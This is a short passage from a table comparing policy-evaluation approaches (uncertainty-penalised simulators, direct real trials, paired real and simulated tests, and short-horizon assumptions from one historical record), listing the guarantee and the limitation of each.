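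| Simulators with uncertain settings, and a safety budget | Penalty on uncertain regions | Safety, if the penalty covers the real error | All the simulators may share an error |
| Many safe, repeatable real trials | Direct testing | A floor for one fixed policy | Nothing about better policies or changed conditions |
| Few real trials, and a simulator that predicts individual results | Paired real and simulated tests | The same, with fewer real trials | No saving if the correlation is low |
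| One historical record and no repeatable trials | A short horizon with explicit assumptions, and a small initial deployment | A floor only if the assumptions hold | The data can't confirm the assumptions |
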